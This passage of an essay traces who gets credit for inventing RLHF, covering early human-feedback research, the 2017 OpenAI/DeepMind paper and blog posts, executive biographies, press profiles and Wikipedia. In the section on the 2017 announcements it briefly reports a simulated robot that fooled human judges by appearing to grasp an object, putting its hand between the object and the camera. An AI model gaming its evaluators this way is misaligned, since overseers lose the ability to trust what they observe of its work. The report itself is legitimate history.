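Page limits explain very little about the missing citations, since both papers had room for another line of references. The last appendix to the paper by Bai and colleagues begins on page 66, and the paper by Ziegler and colleagues includes many pages of sample text.

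Where the older work was published does little to explain why it was later left out. Wilson and colleagues published in 2012 at NIPS, the same conference that later took the 2017 paper and the one by Ibarz and colleagues. COACH appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, another of the field's main meetings. The TAMER paper that Ibarz's group cites did come from a conference on knowledge capture, and Akrour's came from a European machine learning conference. But several of the people who left this work out had already cited it.

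The best explanation is that researchers usually cite their closest predecessor and trust readers to find earlier work through its references. The clearest evidence is the paper by Bai and colleagues, which doesn't cite the 2017 paper, even though Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both and had no motive to deny themselves credit. It instead cites an earlier Anthropic paper by Askell and colleagues, which does cite the 2017 paper.

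Researchers also came to use the Bradley-Terry formula without citing its source, because they treated it as a standard tool. Ibarz and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper when they introduce the formula. The four later groups also fit scores to people's choices with that formula or its extension to several options, but none of them cites Bradley and Terry.

This explanation works less well for the InstructGPT paper, because "originally developed" is a claim about where the method began, which is more serious than leaving out an old reference. Two of its authors, Christiano and Leike, had credited earlier researchers in their own papers. A phrase such as "building on earlier work" would have been enough. The omission looks careless, and there is no good evidence that it was deliberate.

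Careless omissions can still lead to wasted work. If Ziegler and colleagues had been thinking of MacGlashan's virtual-dog experiment, they might have skipped the 1-to-10 ratings they tried and abandoned. But they may have known about the experiment and wanted to test ratings themselves.

Reference lists can't settle that kind of question, because they don't show what people read, what they forgot or which co-author wrote the paragraph on related work. They are also a poor way to count opinions. Amodei co-wrote four of the six papers in the table, and Christiano and Leike co-wrote three each, so the table mostly reflects the citation habits of one circle of colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Within that circle, Ziegler's, Stiennon's and Ouyang's groups all cite Ibarz and colleagues, and anyone who looked up that reference would have found all five earlier groups.

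## How laboratories, biographies and the press tell the origin

People outside the field are more likely to learn where RLHF came from in a news story, an encyclopedia article or a short biography than from a paper's reference list. These accounts often reduce the history to a single word. Writers have credited people with "scaling up", "introducing", "pioneering", "prototyping" or "co-inventing" the method, and these are quite different claims.

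### The announcements of June 2017

OpenAI and DeepMind published posts about the 2017 paper a day apart. In OpenAI's post, Amodei and colleagues wrote that researchers had explored machine learning with human feedback before, "but we've scaled up the approach" to handle much more complicated tasks. They didn't name the earlier researchers, but they linked to their work, with a separate link on each word of "have been explored before".

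In DeepMind's post *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) mention no earlier work on human feedback. They write that their system "departs from classic RL systems" because the agent learns from rewards predicted by a neural network, not rewards it collects in its environment. This is an accurate comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning, but Akrour's simulated robots and Knox and Stone's VI-TAMER agents had already learned from predicted rewards. Someone who read only the post would reasonably conclude that nobody had tried this before.

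The post also slightly overstates the experimental results. Leike and colleagues write that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert is sometimes enough to train the system, "including teaching it entirely new complex behaviours" such as backflips. The researchers taught the backflip themselves, and no layperson in the 2017 paper taught a robot anything new.

OpenAI's post has a footnote about the backflip that matters for the question of credit. Christiano and colleagues had said in the paper that it was unclear how to write a reward for a backflip. According to the footnote, the team did write one, in two hours, and a robot learned to flip with it. The reward for each step was

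backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The robot earns more for spinning backwards faster, and still more for doing so high off the ground. If the last two terms are zero, a spin of 5 earns 6.5 at a height of 1 and 8 at a height of 2. No term rewards landing upright, which may be why Amodei and colleagues found the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip that people had taught in under an hour.

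A backflip can therefore be specified, though it is hard to specify well. This somewhat weakens the argument that the goal taught in the 2017 paper was one nobody could write down. The vivid writing that labellers taught a language model in 2019 is a better example of such a goal.

Both teams were frank about their failures. Amodei and colleagues described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but only appeared to, by putting its hand between the object and the camera. They had to add thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth. Leike and colleagues said that their system failed completely on a couple of Atari games. Teams trying to exaggerate their achievement would probably have left these failures out, so the thin treatment of earlier research looks more like a choice made for general readers. The paper had already given the credit. Even in the abstract,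 Christiano and colleagues claim only that their tasks are more complex than any "previously learned from human feedback", which makes clear that earlier agents had learned from people.

Early press coverage assigned credit as the paper did. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) named both laboratories in its headline and accurately introduced Amodei as "co-author of the paper".

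By 2020, OpenAI was describing its own earlier research as the starting point. It wrote in its post on summarisation that the approach "follows directly from our previous work on learning from human feedback", then mentioned that others had also trained summarisers this way. The statement is true, and it cites the closest predecessor, as the reference lists tend to do.

### Four people's biographies

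The stronger claims are in biographies. Amodei has one on his own website, and the World Economic Forum and Business Roundtable, which both bring business leaders together, have each published one titled *Dario Amodei*. Christiano, who left OpenAI and later worked for the US government, is described in *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, and in the OpenAI Foundation's 2026 announcement that he was joining its board. Leike describes his career on his own website. Brad Knox, who developed TAMER with Stone, has a biography, *Brad Knox*, on the site of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

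The table lists the claims roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Wording | Person | Place in the 2017 paper's author list | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the co-inventor" of RLHF | Dario Amodei | Sixth of six | Amodei's website, World Economic Forum, Business Roundtable |
| "prototyped" RLHF | Jan Leike | Second | Leike's website |
| "pioneered work on" RLHF | Paul Christiano | First | NIST |
| "contributed foundational work on" RLHF | Paul Christiano | First | OpenAI Foundation |
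| "pioneering work on human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning" | Brad Knox | Not an author | MATS |

Ranking the authors by how strongly these accounts credit them almost reverses their order on the paper. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, and the last is often the person who supervised it. That fits this paper, since Christiano is listed first and Amodei, who was his manager, is listed last.

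According to Christiano, Amodei persuaded him to start with feedback from real people. Amodei also co-wrote the 2019 paper on language models and the 2021 paper with the earliest known use of the acronym. He therefore has a good claim to a share of the credit for scaling up the method and a small claim to the name, but none to the original idea, which the 2017 paper credits to others.

The phrase "the co-inventor" is still odd because it suggests that RLHF had two inventors, including Amodei. If writing the 2017 paper makes someone an inventor, there were six. The phrase is also a bigger claim than Amodei and his colleagues made in OpenAI's post, where they said only that they had scaled up an existing approach.

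Leike's verb is the most specific of the five. He places the work at DeepMind, which many accounts of the 2017 paper omit, and presents it as an early version of something that others finished later. This fits his career, because he also worked on InstructGPT and ChatGPT. His claim is plausible, since he was the paper's second author and is listed first among the three who wrote DeepMind's post, but it is hard to check because neither laboratory's post explains who built which part. A strict reader could object that a prototype is the first of its kind and that VI-TAMER came four years earlier.

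NIST uses the word "pioneered" for Christiano's time as head of OpenAI's language-model alignment team. The word is fair for language models, because he built a prototype in mid-2017 and later led the team that made the method work. More than one group can pioneer a method, so the word doesn't rule out credit for Kreutzer's and Jaques's groups.

The OpenAI Foundation's wording is the easiest to defend. Foundational work is work that others build on, and all three of OpenAI's language-model papers cite the 2017 paper. The Foundation had good reason to flatter its new board member, yet it gave less credit to the paper's first author than Amodei's website gives to Amodei, the last author.

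Knox could fairly claim more than his biography does. "Human-in-the-loop" means only that a person takes part while the agent learns. MATS adds that the work won his computer science department's best-dissertation award in 2012, but doesn't connect it with RLHF. He and Stone were the first to combine a learned model of real people's judgements with an agent that planned ahead to maximise the modelled reward. Knox may not think of that as RLHF, or may not care what people call it. Someone who read his biography next to Amodei's would probably not guess that they had worked on closely related methods.

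### One sentence on several websites

Amodei's own site, the World Economic Forum and the Indian business newspaper Mint all use the same sentence: "He is also the co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback." In Mint's *Who is Dario Amodei?*, it directly follows a line about GPT-2 and GPT-3 that also matches his site. The three pages are almost certainly repeating Amodei's own account rather than independently confirming it.

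Business Roundtable words the claim differently, explaining RLHF as a method for training AI systems "to align with human values and preferences" and adding that Anthropic's own models rely on it. That reasonably describes what the method is for today, but in 2017 contractors were choosing between two-second clips of Atari games. Explaining the term by its present use gives an author of the early version credit for everything that later teams added, such as the pre-trained language model and the KL penalty.

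The World Economic Forum's biography wrongly calls Amodei "co-creator of ChatGPT". According to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*, he left OpenAI in December 2020, nearly two years before it released ChatGPT. The InstructGPT paper doesn't list him as an author. The kindest reading is that he helped to create an ancestor of ChatGPT, because he led the development of GPT-3, the model from which InstructGPT started. On his own website, he claims credit for GPT-2 and GPT-3 but not ChatGPT.

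The mistaken claim that Amodei co-created ChatGPT probably came from careless editing. The Forum's biography mentions his doctorate, his job at OpenAI and his invention of RLHF twice each, as if someone had pasted the text from his website after a different biography. The ChatGPT claim is in the first half, which doesn't match his site. It affects credit because a reader who learns in one paragraph that Amodei co-invented RLHF and co-created ChatGPT will naturally assume that he developed the version of RLHF used in ChatGPT.

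Repetition can also make a claim more accurate. Infobae's *Quién es Dario Amodei* (2026), a profile in Spanish, goes through Amodei's career in almost the same order as his website, from GPT-2 and GPT-3 to RLHF, Google Brain, Princeton and Stanford. But the website calls him "the co-inventor" of RLHF, while Infobae says only that he took part in its creation, which doesn't suggest there were two inventors. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) is safer still, describing his work as "central to advancing techniques that use human feedback", which could be true whoever started them.

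Such profiles have multiplied as Anthropic has grown. On 26 October 2026 the company published its prospectus for a stock market listing that could value it at up to $2 trillion, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). One of the articles that followed, Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*, has a paragraph on Tom Brown, the third author of the 2017 paper. It lists his start-up jobs, his two periods at OpenAI and his time at DeepMind, but doesn't mention RLHF. If Amodei is a co-inventor of RLHF, Brown is too, though few readers of the business press would know that.

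The New Indian Express describes Amodei's roles at OpenAI, which readers can check much more easily than a claim that he invented something. He led the safety team and a team that studied how models improve with more training data.

### What "co-inventor" can fairly mean

Amodei can reasonably be called a "co-inventor" of RLHF in a short biography. A hundred words can't cover Cobot, TAMER and a German experiment on chemotherapy, so the biography has to use terms in the sense that most readers know. Most people who have heard of RLHF know it as a method in which people compare outputs and a neural network learns to score them. Christiano and colleagues, including Amodei, built the first such system with real people. In that sense Amodei is one of its inventors, and "co-inventor" makes clear that there were others.

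People don't usually have to start from nothing to be called inventors. People call James Watt the inventor of the steam engine, although Thomas Newcomen's engines had been pumping water out of mines for decades before Watt improved them. His improvements made steam power economical for far more purposes, and the 2017 team did something similar for human feedback.

Historians still have to explain that Watt didn't invent the steam engine, because people who hear that he did take it literally. Similarly, a reader of Amodei's biography can't tell that "reinforcement learning from human feedback" is meant in a narrow sense. The biography's claim is defensible but misleading, and the word "the" makes it worse. "A co-inventor of the modern form of RLHF" would need only a few more words and would be hard to fault.

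### Books, tutorials and newsletters

In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao writes that one of Amodei's teams began exploring "a new technique" in 2017 for aligning AI systems with human preferences. The technique was new to deep reinforcement learning but not to the field, and Hao's sentence doesn't mention DeepMind, which supplied half of the paper's authors. She calls the backflip a "toy problem", which is a little harsh for work that also covered seven Atari games but makes sense in comparison with a chatbot.

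Hao's book also has evidence for crediting Amodei. He told her in 2019 that he wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on", one strong enough for a real conversation about human values. The first GPT model was too limited for that. By her account, this was one reason he worked with Alec Radford to build GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues then trained on human choices. If so, Amodei contributed to the language-model version of RLHF partly by helping to build a model good enough to learn from feedback. His website lists GPT-2 and RLHF as separate achievements, but Hao describes them as parts of one plan.

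Tutorials tend to start the story in 2017. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, from the machine learning tools company Weights & Biases, opens by claiming that OpenAI "introduced the idea" of using human feedback that year. The rest of the sentence limits the claim to deep reinforcement learning tasks at scale, which makes it nearly right. Later, the tutorial describes the 2017 paper's main achievement as scaling "these techniques" economically, which implies that they already existed. But a hurried reader will remember the opening, which leaves out DeepMind. Amodei had corrected the same omission on LessWrong in 2017.

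Gwern is more careful in *GPT-2 Preference Learning*, an account of training GPT-2 to write better poetry and music. After mentioning other examples of preference learning, Gwern writes that "the kind of preference learning I am using here" came from OpenAI's 2017 paper. This also leaves out DeepMind, but the words "the kind of" limit the claim to one version of the method.

*RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, states that "Human feedback is not new" and credits a series of OpenAI papers with making it popular in language processing. Nothing in the record contradicts this. Popularising the method was a real achievement, and it is probably the main reason so many people think OpenAI invented RLHF.

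### The argument on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's article on RLHF is closer to the record than most biographies. It describes RLHF as one of the most widely used ways of learning from human feedback, but not the first successful one, and says most earlier attempts were narrow or broke down on more complex tasks. It credits OpenAI with the algorithm "as used today", traces that algorithm to research on continuing and summarising text, and says InstructGPT popularised it.

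This division of credit is sensible and agrees with the evidence that the standard recipe for language models dates from 2019. But it depends on defining RLHF as one particular method, since the earlier methods could not have come before RLHF if the term covered the whole family. Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF more broadly and would include several of those earlier methods.

On Wikipedia's *Talk:Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where editors discuss the article, one editor complained that anyone who wanted to know "who first thought up this cool idea" would think it was OpenAI, in 2020. The editor pointed to a 2010 paper on TAMER and suggested that the article cover the early work in more detail.

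The complaint is fair, because saying who introduced "the algorithm as used today" answers a narrower question than most readers have in mind, and many won't notice the difference.

But the editor also made a mistake that favours the earlier researchers. In the comment, the editor cites a 2011 paper as having "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" in its title. The editor probably meant the Mountain Car paper by Knox, Setapen and Stone, which has "with" instead of "from" in its title. That paper is also a poor example of RLHF, because the car's task had its own reward. If the editor meant another paper with the exact phrase, that paper would predate the earliest known use of the phrase by eight years.

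### The Turing Award

In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave its Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning. The press release lists ChatGPT as one of the field's major achievements. ACM (2025) says developers trained it in two phases, the second using RLHF "to capture human expectations".

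ACM's release about Barto and Sutton doesn't credit anyone with inventing RLHF, although the same passage names Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun as pioneers of deep learning. ACM had no need to settle who invented a later technique in a release about Barto and Sutton, so the omission is not evidence for or against any of the candidates. The release does present RLHF as one use of reinforcement learning, a general method.

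ACM's history of reinforcement learning starts much earlier than the usual accounts of RLHF. It begins with animal trainers, who have used rewards for thousands of years, and moves on to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that machines could learn from rewards and punishments and reported some early experiments. The term RLHF is rarely used broadly enough to cover Turing's proposal. If it were, he would have a better claim to the idea than anyone at OpenAI, DeepMind or the University of Texas.

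Barto and Sutton have a more practical connection with RLHF. ACM credits them and other researchers with developing policy-gradient methods, the type of algorithm that Christiano and colleagues and the InstructGPT team both used. This gives them a share of the credit for one component of RLHF, and ACM didn't claim more for them.
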